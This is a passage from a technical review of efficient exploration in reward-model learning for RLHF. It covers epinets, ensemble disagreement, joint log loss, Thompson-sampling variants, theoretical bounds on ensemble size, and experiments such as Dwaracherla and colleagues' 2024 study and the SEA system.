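*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a notation that covers all these designs. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, which the learner draws at random from a fixed reference distribution. For a reward model, the output is $r_\theta(x, y \mid z)$. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible reward function, and variation across $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble of ten, $z$ is a whole number from 1 to 10. Thompson sampling draws one $z$ and uses it for every candidate response.

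The index doesn't have to be the number of a member. Osband, Wen and colleagues let it be a vector of Gaussian random numbers and feed it to a small extra network, which they call an epinet:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}\big(\phi(x), z\big) + \sigma^{P}\big(\phi(x), z\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is an ordinary network and $\phi(x)$ denotes its internal features. The term $\sigma^L$ is trainable, and $\sigma^P$ is a fixed prior network. Training the epinet doesn't change the features. One pass through the large network is enough for any number of draws, and the draws can give an unlimited number of different functions.

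On the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage over ensembles also holds when the test images differ from the training images. This is encouraging for RLHF, where the responses change as the policy does. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses epinets to choose actions, but with small networks. Asghari and colleagues chose plain ensembles of heads, as did Dwaracherla and colleagues, who mention better architectures as a topic for future work.

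### Testing uncertainty with joint predictions

The ImageNet result was about joint predictions because a single prediction of 50% can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Osband, Wen and colleagues distinguish the two by examining the probability a model assigns to several labels at once.

Suppose two raters compare the same pair of responses. In model A, every reward function gives the first response a 50% chance of winning. In model B, half the reward functions give it a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. Both models predict 50% for a single rater, but they give different probabilities that the two raters will agree.

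| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pick the first response | 25% | 41% |
| Both raters pick the second response | 25% | 41% |
| The raters disagree | 50% | 18% |

The joint log loss scores such predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole set of labels, averaging over the index only after multiplying:

$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} P(c_t \mid x_t, y_t, y_t', z)\Big]$$

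Here $c_t$ is the choice made in comparison $t$. Model A's expected joint loss is 1.39 whether raters pick the first response 90% of the time or are evenly split. Model B's is 1.16 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. The loss on single labels is 0.69 for both models in both cases. So joint loss favors a model with epistemic uncertainty only when raters have a preference to learn.

Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that a model can have a low loss on single labels and still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas a low enough joint loss guarantees nearly optimal choices in any decision problem. Randomly chosen inputs usually have little to do with each other, so a test needs a great many of them for the joint loss to be informative. Researchers therefore use a dyadic version, which draws two inputs at random and tests predictions for repeated labels on just those two.

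Dwaracherla and colleagues ran the dyadic test on reward models trained on 40,000 queries. A single reward model and their ensemble had similar losses on single labels, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss. They call this a sanity check, which seems right. A single reward model treats all labels as independent, so it can't do well on the joint test, and beating it doesn't show that the ensemble's spread is the right size. Comparing ensembles with and without bootstrapping would test that better.

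### Why disagreement must be about differences

With reward models, unlike image classifiers, no number of labels can determine a constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. Each member of an ensemble ends up with its own constant, which depends on its starting weights.

The spread of raw scores can be a misleading measure of an ensemble's uncertainty. Suppose three members give response A scores of 2, 5 and 11, and response B scores of 1, 4 and 10. The scores for A have a standard deviation of 4.6, which looks like great uncertainty. But all three members score A higher by 1 and give it a 73% chance of being preferred, so they agree completely about the rater's likely choice. Members can also disagree about which response is better even though their raw scores vary little, as when one scores A at 1 and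 B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1.

The remedy is to compute the difference within each member first and only then compare members:

$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big[r(x,y \mid z) - r(x,y' \mid z)\big]$$

Asghari and colleagues also use the variance of the predicted preference. The two measures differ because the logistic curve flattens out. If one member puts A's reward ahead by 4 and another by 6, their estimates of the difference are far apart, but they give A nearly the same probability of being preferred, 98.2% and 99.8%, so another label on that pair would provide little information.

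Thompson sampling avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every candidate's reward doesn't change which one scores highest. Dwaracherla and colleagues' pseudocode for their variance-based rule computes the preference as $R/(R+R')$, which would depend on the constant. Their description of the model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which exponentiates the rewards, so the pseudocode probably omits the exponentials by mistake.

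### Alternatives to an ensemble of heads

Other methods differ in how much of the reward model they let vary. In the table, $W$, $H$ and $A$ are the numbers of parameters in the language model, a head and an adapter, respectively, $k$ is the number of ensemble members, and $d$ is the number of features from the last layer.

| Method | Numbers to store | What differs between draws |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | $k(W + H)$ | The whole network |
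| Low-rank-adapter ensemble | $W + k(H + A)$ | The head and a small change to the language model |
| Ensemble of heads | $W + kH$ | The head |
| Last-layer Bayesian method | about $W + d^2$ | The final linear weights |
| Dropout | $W + H$ | Which units are switched off |

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of weights added to a large network to modify it without changing its original weights. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ensembles of three separate reward models, three heads and three adapters, all built on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Separate models and adapters did best when the rewards were used for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, three separate models didn't fit in memory, and adapters again did best on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, adapters averaged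 4.35, heads 4.20 and separate models 4.16, with margins of error of 0.10 to 0.14, so that ranking is uncertain.

Adapters performed poorly on a language model that had not been trained to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first had to train the whole network on part of the preference data. All the ensemble members share the results of that training.

These experiments also provide little evidence about exploration, because Zhang and colleagues used the ensembles to get more accurate rewards. Averaging the members' scores worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the average, so using the disagreement added no measurable benefit, possibly because they took the standard deviation of raw scores, which includes the arbitrary constants. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also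 uses adapters to penalise uncertain rewards, not to seek them out.

Dropout switches off random units during training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated runs of the same network give different outputs, which some researchers treat as draws from a posterior. This method needs no extra parameters, but it is a poor guide to exploration. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that the spread of the outputs stays the same however many times the dataset is copied. A real posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as new evidence. With 300 measurements in the earlier example instead of three, its standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.06. The three researchers admit that their proof is somewhat contrived. Later versions of dropout adjust the dropout rate to the data, but they don't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves.

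Last-layer Bayesian methods look more promising. They treat the features $\phi(x,y)$ as fixed and put a posterior only on the final linear weights. If those weights have prior variance $s^2$, the Laplace approximation has the inverse covariance

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{s^2} I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, \Delta\phi_i\, \Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted preference. An evenly matched comparison gets a weight of 0.25, while one with a 98.2% favourite gets about 0.02. The uncertainty about a new pair is $\Delta\phi^\top \Sigma\, \Delta\phi$, which uses only differences, so the constants cancel.

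With 2,000 features, the matrix has four million entries and is easy to store. Lu and Van Roy's objection about multiple peaks doesn't apply either, because the posterior of a linear Bradley–Terry model with a Gaussian prior has only one peak. The method's uncertainty also shrinks at the right rate as labels accumulate, unlike that of an ensemble without added noise. However, the method treats the features as fixed, so it can't represent uncertainty about whether the language model's features capture the right properties of a response. If training changes the features, the old matrix no longer describes them.

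### How many members are enough?

A small ensemble is a coarse approximation even if every member is an exact draw from the posterior. A response with a 1% chance of being the best has about a 10% chance of scoring highest under at least one of ten members, and a 63% chance with 100 members. If it scores highest under none of them, Thompson sampling won't pick it until training changes some member's scores enough to put it first. Variance estimates are also rough. If rewards are normally distributed, the standard error is about 47% of the true variance with ten members and about 14% with 100.

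Theorists have studied the question in linear bandits, where the reward is again linear in $d$ known features but the learner observes it directly, with noise. Lu and Van Roy gave the first bound. With 16 actions and 20,000 rounds, it guarantees an extra loss per round below a tenth of the gap between the best and worst actions only if the ensemble has about 134,000 members. Exact Thompson sampling would need only 20,000 posterior draws. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) report in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* that the proof of the bound is incorrect.

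Janz and colleagues prove that an ensemble with on the order of $d \log T$ members is enough to keep regret over $T$ rounds to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, however many actions there are. This matches the known guarantee for Thompson sampling. An earlier regret bound for the same number of members was larger by a factor of $d$. They prove the new bound by showing that at least a tenth of the members are always optimistic in every direction, so choosing a member at random regularly leads to trying whatever might be best.

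They also prove that an ensemble of $d/2$ or fewer members can fail badly. In their example, an action can be any vector of length up to 1, so the best action under each member points in the direction of that member's weights. All the data then come from actions that are combinations of the members' starting weights, so training never moves a member outside the space of those combinations. If the true reward lies mostly outside that space, training can't recover it. With 2,000 features, this would rule out any ensemble of 1,000 or fewer members. But the failure doesn't carry over directly to language models, because their candidate responses come from the policy and not from the members' weights, so labels can push the members in new directions.

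*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, September 2026) reduced the sufficient number of ensemble members to order $d \log d + d \log\log T$, with the same regret. The algorithm tracks a matrix that summarises how much data it has in each direction. When the data have grown enough in some direction (doubled, in the main theorem), it replaces the members' accumulated noise with new noise that matches the current data, while keeping all the observations. The matrix changes little between these replacements, so the proof needs fewer members to cover every case. In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, 178 members had about the same regret as 553 under the older method, and the run took about 30% less time.

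These figures leave out the constants in the theorems. Janz and colleagues' theorem has a constant of 2,000, which gives more than 50 million members for 2,000 features and 20,000 rounds. Even without constants, the formula Hwang and Oh used in their simulation would give nearly 20,000 members. The ensembles in the language-model experiments have 10 and 100 members.

The theorems also concern a different kind of ensemble. To guarantee enough optimism, Janz and colleagues make the members' spread more than 350 times as wide as the matching posterior's. The reward-model ensembles train without added noise and are probably narrower than the posterior. So the theorems don't show that ten heads are too few or that more heads trained the same way would be enough.

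Hwang and Oh leave nonlinear rewards to future work. Sun and colleagues prove two results for them, but only for a fixed list of options. The first covers models that link a linear score to the outcome through a curve such as the logistic, which is close to a linear Bradley–Terry model. It requires an initial phase of order $d^4$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of features, or more than $10^{13}$ rounds for 2,000 features. The second covers neural networks. The number of ensemble members grows only with the number of options times $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, but the network's width must grow at least as fast as $T^7$. For 20,000 rounds that is more than $10^{30}$ units per layer, and a network that wide behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features.

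Sun and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks, each 20 units wide, and found competitive regret over 10,000 rounds with 50 options. Lu and Van Roy also reported good results from a few small neural networks. Small ensembles can work on problems of that size, but no existing theorem explains why.

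## What did the first tests on language models find?

Researchers chose queries by ensemble disagreement before they applied RLHF to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels. They drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every query they planned to send, then kept the pairs on which the three models' predicted preferences varied most.

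They called this a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how useful each label would be. In some tasks, picking pairs at random worked better. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, say that disagreement helped in about three quarters of tasks.

Reducing the number of labels was also less urgent then. A rater needed three to five seconds per pair of clips, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for the same run cost $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing labels further would bring diminishing returns. Text takes longer to judge. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per pair of summaries, and at that rate 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work.

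Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement to change how a simulated robot arm behaved. The arm's training reward was the average of three reward models plus a bonus for their disagreement:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, r_{\text{std}}$$

The weight $\beta_t$ shrank during training, so the arm first explored movements that the reward models scored differently and later concentrated on those they scored highly. The standard deviation is computed from raw scores, which can include arbitrary constants. Liang and colleagues kept all scores between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of these constants.

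With 10,000 labels from a scripted teacher, the success rate on the Sweep Into task rose from 0.8 to 1.0, but the 0.8 had a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. On Door Unlock with 2,500 labels, the rate went from 0.64 to 0.8, with standard deviations of at least 0.4. The bonus may well help, but five runs per task are too few to show how much.

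### Early attempts with text

Gleave and Irving ran what seems to be the first test of these ideas on reward models for language and found no benefit. They used recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the learner picked one of 16 unlabeled comparisons and received its label, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Each ensemble member was a copy of a 417-million-parameter language model with a new random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. Bootstrapping gave each member a different half of the data.

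Researchers tried three ways to choose which comparisons a reward-model ensemble should learn from. The first took the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, and the second took the one the ensemble's members disagreed on most. The third used Thompson sampling, taking the comparison that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of the three led to significantly better predictions of people's choices on new comparisons than picking at random.

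To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a simulated rater whose exact probabilities they knew. This let them check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. They suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model were too similar, and guessed that thousands of members might be enough.

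Two proposals from 2023 were more promising, but neither used real language. In *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, instead of a separate reward model. They kept an ensemble of up to 50 policies and drew one for each prompt to write both responses. They aimed to reproduce the full distribution of a population's preferences rather than find one best response. In an artificial language with two tokens, the ensemble learned faster than a single policy.

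Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Thomas*, retrained a reward model from new random weights every round, treated the result as one draw from the posterior and trained the policy against it. In their smaller test, prompts and responses were single tokens from a vocabulary of 180, and rewards came from a random mathematical function. The larger test used 50-token responses and rewards from another artificial function. Their method scored higher than fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but neither test shows whether a reward model can represent uncertainty about text that people would read.

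### The 2024 experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues moved to a working language model and reported what they believed were the first substantial benefits of active exploration in such a model. Each round started with 32 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of requests for help. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and an exploration rule picked two of them for the simulated rater.

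The 32 new labels went into a store that held only the latest 3,200. The reward model then trained on random batches from this store before the next round. It was one small head on the frozen language model, or ten heads for the rules that needed an ensemble. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units. Adding heads improved double Thompson sampling up to about ten heads and made little difference after that.

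Dwaracherla and colleagues measured the win rate on 2,048 prompts that the learner had not trained on. For each prompt, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, and the simulated rater compared this pick with a single ordinary response.

They compared four rules:

| Rule | Reward model it needs | How it picks two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | Takes two ordinary samples |
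| Boltzmann | One head | Draws two at random, favouring high scores |
| Infomax | Ensemble | Takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most |
| Double Thompson sampling | Ensemble | Takes the top response under each of two draws |

Boltzmann exploration picks candidate $y_n$ with probability

$$q_n = \frac{e^{r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_m)/\tau}}$$

and then picks a second response from the rest in the same way. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. For example, suppose three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first pick is the best candidate 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst one 9%. At 10, the chances are nearly even (37%, 33% and 30%) and the rule is close to passive exploration. At 0.1, it picks the best candidate more than 99.9% of the time.

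Dwaracherla and colleagues tried Boltzmann exploration at temperatures from 0 to 1,000, and low ones did best. At low temperatures, the method mostly compares the two responses that the reward model already scores highest. Always taking the top response and drawing only the second at random did no better. With only one reward model, the method can't distinguish a response that raters would dislike from one that is just unfamiliar.

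Double Thompson sampling could redraw its second response up to 30 times before falling back to a random candidate. With ten heads, this fallback is rare if even one head scores a different response highest, because all 30 draws would miss that head only about 4% of the time.

### What the experiment found

Averaged over five random seeds, active exploration produced higher win rates than passive exploration for the same number of labels, and double Thompson sampling did best. It needed roughly 3,000 queries to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. However, it required more generated text, since 3,000 queries with 100 candidate responses each take 300,000 responses, while 30,000 passive queries with two each take 60,000.

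Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later levelled off far below double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information that didn't help identify the best responses. Both rules used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, so performance also depended on how the learner used those estimates.

Boltzmann exploration was the best rule tested that used a single reward model, but it still performed much worse than double Thompson sampling. In the dyadic test, the ten-head ensemble was much better than the single reward model only at joint predictions. This suggests that the advantage came from representing uncertainty rather than from generally better predictions of preferences, though the test compared the reward models separately from the exploration rules.

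Dwaracherla and colleagues also tracked predictions for one prompt from the evaluation set, comparing the response that double Thompson sampling eventually ranked higher with the one that Boltzmann exploration ranked higher. The simulated rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. During training, the ensemble's average prediction for this figure sometimes fell below 50%, which wrongly ranked the second response higher. But the value two standard deviations above the average stayed over 50%, so some of the ensemble's plausible reward functions still ranked the first response higher. By 40,000 queries the average was over 50% too, while the single reward model used with Boltzmann exploration still ranked the second response higher.

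The example illustrates how uncertainty could keep an underrated response under consideration, but one prompt is weak evidence that this happens often. The difference between the two responses is also small. A rater would need to compare them about 170 times to show with 95% confidence that the first wins more than half the time. The prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither learner got a label on it, and the recovery must have come from labels on other prompts, through whatever features the responses shared.

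All the win-rate curves eventually flattened. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model. If so, the size of the heads was probably not the limit, because in a separate test single heads with up to 2,048 units per layer did no better than those with 128. Instead, the frozen language model may not represent everything the rater responds to. The best of Gemini Nano's 100 responses also limits how high the win rate can go.

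### Why did it work this time?

Gleave and Irving's explanation for their failure was that ensemble members from one pretrained model are too alike. This doesn't fit easily with Dwaracherla and colleagues' success, because ten small heads on the same frozen model should be even more alike. One difference is that Dwaracherla and colleagues used a penalty to keep each head near its own starting weights. Gleave and Irving had no such penalty, and their members differed at the start only in a single linear layer.

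There were also many more queries to choose from. Gleave and Irving's learner picked one of 16 existing comparisons, whereas 100 candidates can form 4,950 pairs. Gleave and Irving warned that a fixed pool might hide the benefits of active learning, because newly written pairs could be more informative.

The two experiments measured different things as well. Gleave and Irving tested whether the reward model predicted people's choices between ordinary summaries. Thompson sampling concentrates labels on responses that might be the best, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help with comparisons between two mediocre ones. The win rate in the 2024 experiment depends on picking the best of 100 responses, which is what double Thompson sampling gathers data for. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered most, or how much depended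 on replacing human labels with simulated ones.

### How far do the results carry?

The 2024 experiment kept the language model fixed. The reward model therefore only had to rank responses from one unchanging source, which is easier than ranking responses from a model that changes as it trains. With a fixed language model, training also could not make rare but good kinds of response more common. Asghari and colleagues later removed this limitation by updating the language model along with the reward model.

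The simulated rater was a second weakness, because it both supplied the labels and scored the results. It matched the human choices in Anthropic's data about 75% of the time, but people's choices are noisy, so no predictor could match them all. When the simulator labelled the same pair twice, its two choices agreed 62% of the time on average, which is what happens if the favourite in a typical pair wins about three quarters of the time. If human choices are equally noisy, 75% is near the most that any predictor could achieve.

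The more serious doubt is whether the simulator accurately scores responses unlike those in its training data. Picking the best of 100 favours unusually high-scoring responses, and some may score highly because of the simulator's errors. A rule that learns the simulator's preferences faster would also learn those errors faster, and the resulting rise in win rate would be mistaken for progress. A panel of people judging the final responses could have checked this at modest cost, even with simulated training labels.

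The tenfold figure may overstate the advantage of double Thompson sampling, because each learner could store only 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling reached the same win rate as the passive learner before its store was full, whereas the passive learner had discarded about nine tenths of its 30,000 labels by the time it got there. The discarded labels had already influenced the heads' weights, but a developer who paid for 30,000 labels would normally keep training on all of them, and passive exploration might then need fewer to reach the same win rate.

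Ratios of this kind are also sensitive to small measurement errors where a curve is nearly flat. Suppose passive exploration gains 0.1 percentage points of win rate per 1,000 queries near its plateau. An error of half a percentage point in the measured win rate would then shift the number of passive queries by 5,000. Asghari and colleagues, who include three of the 2024 paper's four authors, put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times. They cite the 2024 paper as part of that work, so its tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with theirs unless tenfold was the largest saving on the curve.

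Tuning would reduce the saving in practice. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and numbers of training steps. With a simulator, these trials required only computing, but a developer with human raters would need new labels for many of them, because changing the reward model changes which queries an active rule selects.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggested that exploration could reduce the number of queries needed by several orders of magnitude when queries run into the billions. They hoped this might bring "superhuman creativity" decades sooner, since people can recognise brilliant ideas they couldn't have produced. They based the forecast on a graph of how many queries each rule needs to reach the same win rate. The curves looked concave to them, though they admitted that the plots weren't conclusive, and they inferred that the advantage grows with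 the amount of data.

Their description of the graph doesn't support that inference. It puts the queries for double Thompson sampling on the horizontal axis and those for the alternative on the vertical axis. A concave curve starting at zero would then mean the advantage shrinks. The inference holds if the axes are swapped, which is probably what they intended.

Even so, a billion queries is more than 30,000 times the 30,000 at which they measured the tenfold saving, and that result is consistent with very different savings at larger scales. The saving could stay tenfold. But if the number of queries double Thompson sampling needed grew as the passive number raised to the power 0.78, which also gives about 3,000 at 30,000, the saving at a billion would be about a hundredfold. The flattening win rates make any such extrapolation harder to interpret, because more labels of the same kind no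 longer improve a learner's responses once it has reached its plateau. Billions of labels would be useful only to a larger reward model or a policy that keeps learning, and the 2024 experiment tested neither.

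## Should a rater compare the most promising responses or the most uncertain ones?

Double Thompson sampling compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best. Infomax compares the two responses for which the ensemble's predictions of the winner differ most, regardless of how likely either is to be the best. In a test by Dwaracherla and colleagues, infomax learned quickly at first and then fell far behind. This seems to favour comparing promising responses, but their language model stayed fixed throughout. Liu and colleagues trained the language model too and got a different ranking. In their tests, the rule that worked best for paid raters combined the two approaches.

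### Infomax and the mixed rule

In its Bradley–Terry form, infomax picks its pair by

$$(y, y') = \arg\max_{b,\,b'} \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,b \mid z) - r(x,b' \mid z)\big)\Big]$$

The mixed rule picks the first response by Thompson sampling, with one random draw $z_1$, and uses disagreement only to find it an opponent:

$$y = \arg\max_b r(x,b \mid z_1), \qquad y' = \arg\max_b \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid z) - r(x,b \mid z)\big)\Big]$$

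With 20 candidates, infomax checks 190 pairs and the mixed rule checks 19. The mixed rule also needs no redraws, because a response compared with itself has zero variance.

González, Dai and colleagues (2017) proposed the mixed rule in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, a method for finding the best setting of a design when people can only compare two settings at a time. They also explain why the rule should use the variance of the predicted preference and not the variance of the label. If $p_z$ is the preference that member $z$ predicts and $\bar p$ is the average over members, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

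$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big[p_z\big]$$

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. When two responses are tied, the first term stays near 0.25 no matter how many labels are collected, so a learner that selected pairs for their uncertain labels would keep selecting ties.

González and colleagues tested the rule on four mathematical functions with one or two inputs, allowing 200 comparisons per run. The mixed rule consistently did best. Pure exploration gave reasonable results but did worse with two inputs, where there was more space to cover. In a later comparison, *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021), the mixed rule came fourth of nine. Maximally Uncertain Challenge tied for first with one other rule.

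### A worked example

Suppose the policy has written four responses to a prompt, and an ensemble of three members gives them these rewards:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.4 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| D | −3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Members 1 and 3 rank A first, and member 2 ranks B first, so double Thompson sampling compares A with B.

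The other rules require the predicted preferences. The variances below use the number of ensemble members minus one as the divisor, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' version of infomax.

| Preference | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over D | 99% | 12% | 94% | 0.24 |
| B over C | 52% | 98% | 33% | 0.11 |
| A over C | 65% | 97% | 52% | 0.05 |
| A over B | 62% | 38% | 69% | 0.03 |
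| A over D | 99% | 82% | 94% | 0.01 |
| B over D | 99% | 88% | 88% | 0.004 |

Infomax compares C with D, though no member ranks either first. The mixed rule starts with A two-thirds of the time and with B otherwise. It then compares that response with C, because the members disagree most about how C would do.

A rule that picks the pair with the highest label variance would have chosen A and B, whose variance is 0.246, over C and D, whose variance is 0.217. But only about 7% of the variance for A and B is epistemic, compared with 73% for C and D.

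The rules also differ in how good an answer they would give a user. If each ensemble member is equally likely to be right, the expected regret, in units of reward, is 0.30 for double Thompson sampling, 0.91 for the mixed rule and 2.42 for infomax.

### Can a label on two poor responses be useful?

Asking a rater to compare C and D is the best of the six possible queries in this small ensemble, although it looks wasteful. There are only three possible reward functions, so learning which member is right about C and D also shows which is right about A and B. If the rater prefers D, Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that member 2 is right, and B is probably the best response. If the rater prefers C, that probability falls to 6%. On average, the query raises the chance of correctly naming the best response from 67% to 94%. One label on A and B leaves it at 67%, because A remains more likely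 to be the best whichever response the rater prefers.

The result changes if the two disagreements are unrelated. Suppose the ensemble has nine members, each combining one original member's scores for A and B with one original member's scores for C and D. Every member still ranks A or B first, and infomax still compares C with D. But labels on C and D now provide no information about A and B, so the chance of naming the best response stays at 67% however many labels the rater gives.

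Real reward models probably lie between these cases. With few labels, ensemble members may disagree about broad matters, such as how much detail people like, and a label on almost any pair helps settle those. Later, disagreements may be more specific to particular kinds of response, so learning about bad responses would help less with good ones. That would fit infomax's early lead and later plateau in the 2024 test, but nobody has measured how the disagreements change.

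### The Sample-Efficient Alignment system

Liu and colleagues built the mixed rule into a system called SEA, short for Sample-Efficient Alignment. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses.
2. SEA picks an ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest.
3. If the labels come from paid raters, SEA picks the second response by the mixed rule. If they come from live users, it uses double Thompson sampling.
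4. The preference oracle labels the pair 70% of the time. The rest of the time, the ensemble does.
5. The ensemble trains on random batches of all the oracle labels so far.
6. The policy trains on the newly labelled pair.

In practice SEA handles 128 prompts at a time, and the oracle supplies all the labels for the first 1,000 samples.

The ensemble has 20 heads, of the same size and with the same kind of penalty as those of Dwaracherla and colleagues, on a frozen language model of 0.4 billion parameters. This model is separate from the policy, so the heads' inputs don't shift as the policy trains. (The printed loss has a minus sign before the penalty, which would push the heads away from their starting weights, but the text describes the opposite.)

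SEA trains its policy partly on pairs labelled by randomly chosen members of the ensemble. Thompson sampling calls for the best response under the drawn reward function among all possible texts, but SEA searches only the 20 that the policy has written. Liu and colleagues worry that a policy trained only on oracle labels would average out the ensemble's uncertainty, so a kind of response that only one member favours might never appear among the 20. The labels from individual members train the policy to write responses that those members like.

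The ensemble's labels also give the policy more training on the same budget, adding about three labels for every seven from the oracle. Liu and colleagues compare this to Dyna, a 1990 design in which an agent learns a model of its environment and then practises on it. The ensemble is never trained on its own labels, because that would make it more certain of its own guesses. The policy is still trained on the ensemble's mistakes. Where members disagree, their errors partly cancel out across many labels, but an error that all of them share doesn't.

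*AERO* (2026), which describes SEA as the closest earlier work, uses ensemble disagreement to route requests for oracle feedback.

### How much did SEA save?

Liu and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They started from Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that already had some training in summarising. An eight-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork acted as the rater. They used 50,000 training prompts with a limit of 50,000 queries, and ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

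They trained the policies with three losses that learn directly from preference pairs: DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three depend on how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

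| Loss | Formula | Effect as $h$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | The push weakens but never stops |
| IPO | $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | The push stops at $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and then reverses |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-\beta h)$ | The push stops at $h = 1/\beta$ |

With SLiC, for example, Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2, so a pair stops affecting the policy once $h$ reaches 5. At that point, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was at the start.

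SEA beat both offline training and passive online training in all nine combinations of model size and loss. With DPO, it needed only a fifth to a half as many queries as passive online training to reach the same win rate. At one billion parameters, offline training levelled off at a win rate of about 70% against the starting model under all three losses, and SEA gained more with DPO than with the other two losses.

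SEA needs fewer labels but more computing. It generates 20 responses per query, while passive exploration generates two, so SEA needs two to five times as much generated text to reach the same win rate, and more once the prompts labelled by the ensemble are counted. With human raters, the reduction in labels is still likely to be worth the extra computing.

Liu and colleagues also ran two earlier exploration methods that work only with DPO. APL (active preference learning) selects pairs using the rewards implied by the policy itself. It learned much faster than passive training at one billion parameters but about equally fast at 6.9 billion. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested an APL-style rule on more modern models and likewise found little consistent advantage over random pairs. XPO (exploratory preference optimization) adds a term to the DPO loss that favours optimism about untried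 responses. It slightly improved the final result at one billion parameters but did worse than passive training at the larger sizes.

These comparisons may favor SEA somewhat. Liu and colleagues ran APL and XPO with the settings recommended in the original papers, whose experiments had only a few rounds of data collection, but they tuned the penalty strength for their own ensemble, though only coarsely.

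### Which parts of SEA matter?

Liu and colleagues trained seven one-billion-parameter versions of the system with DPO to separate the effects of its parts. Some answered test prompts directly with the policy, while others used the ensemble to pick the best of several responses.

| Response at test time | Exploration | What learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Passive | Policy | Lowest of the three |
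| Policy | Active | Policy and ensemble | Middle |
| Policy | Active | Policy and ensemble, with ensemble-made labels | Highest |
| Best-of-N | Passive | Policy and ensemble | Lowest of the three |
| Best-of-N | Active | Policy and ensemble | Middle |
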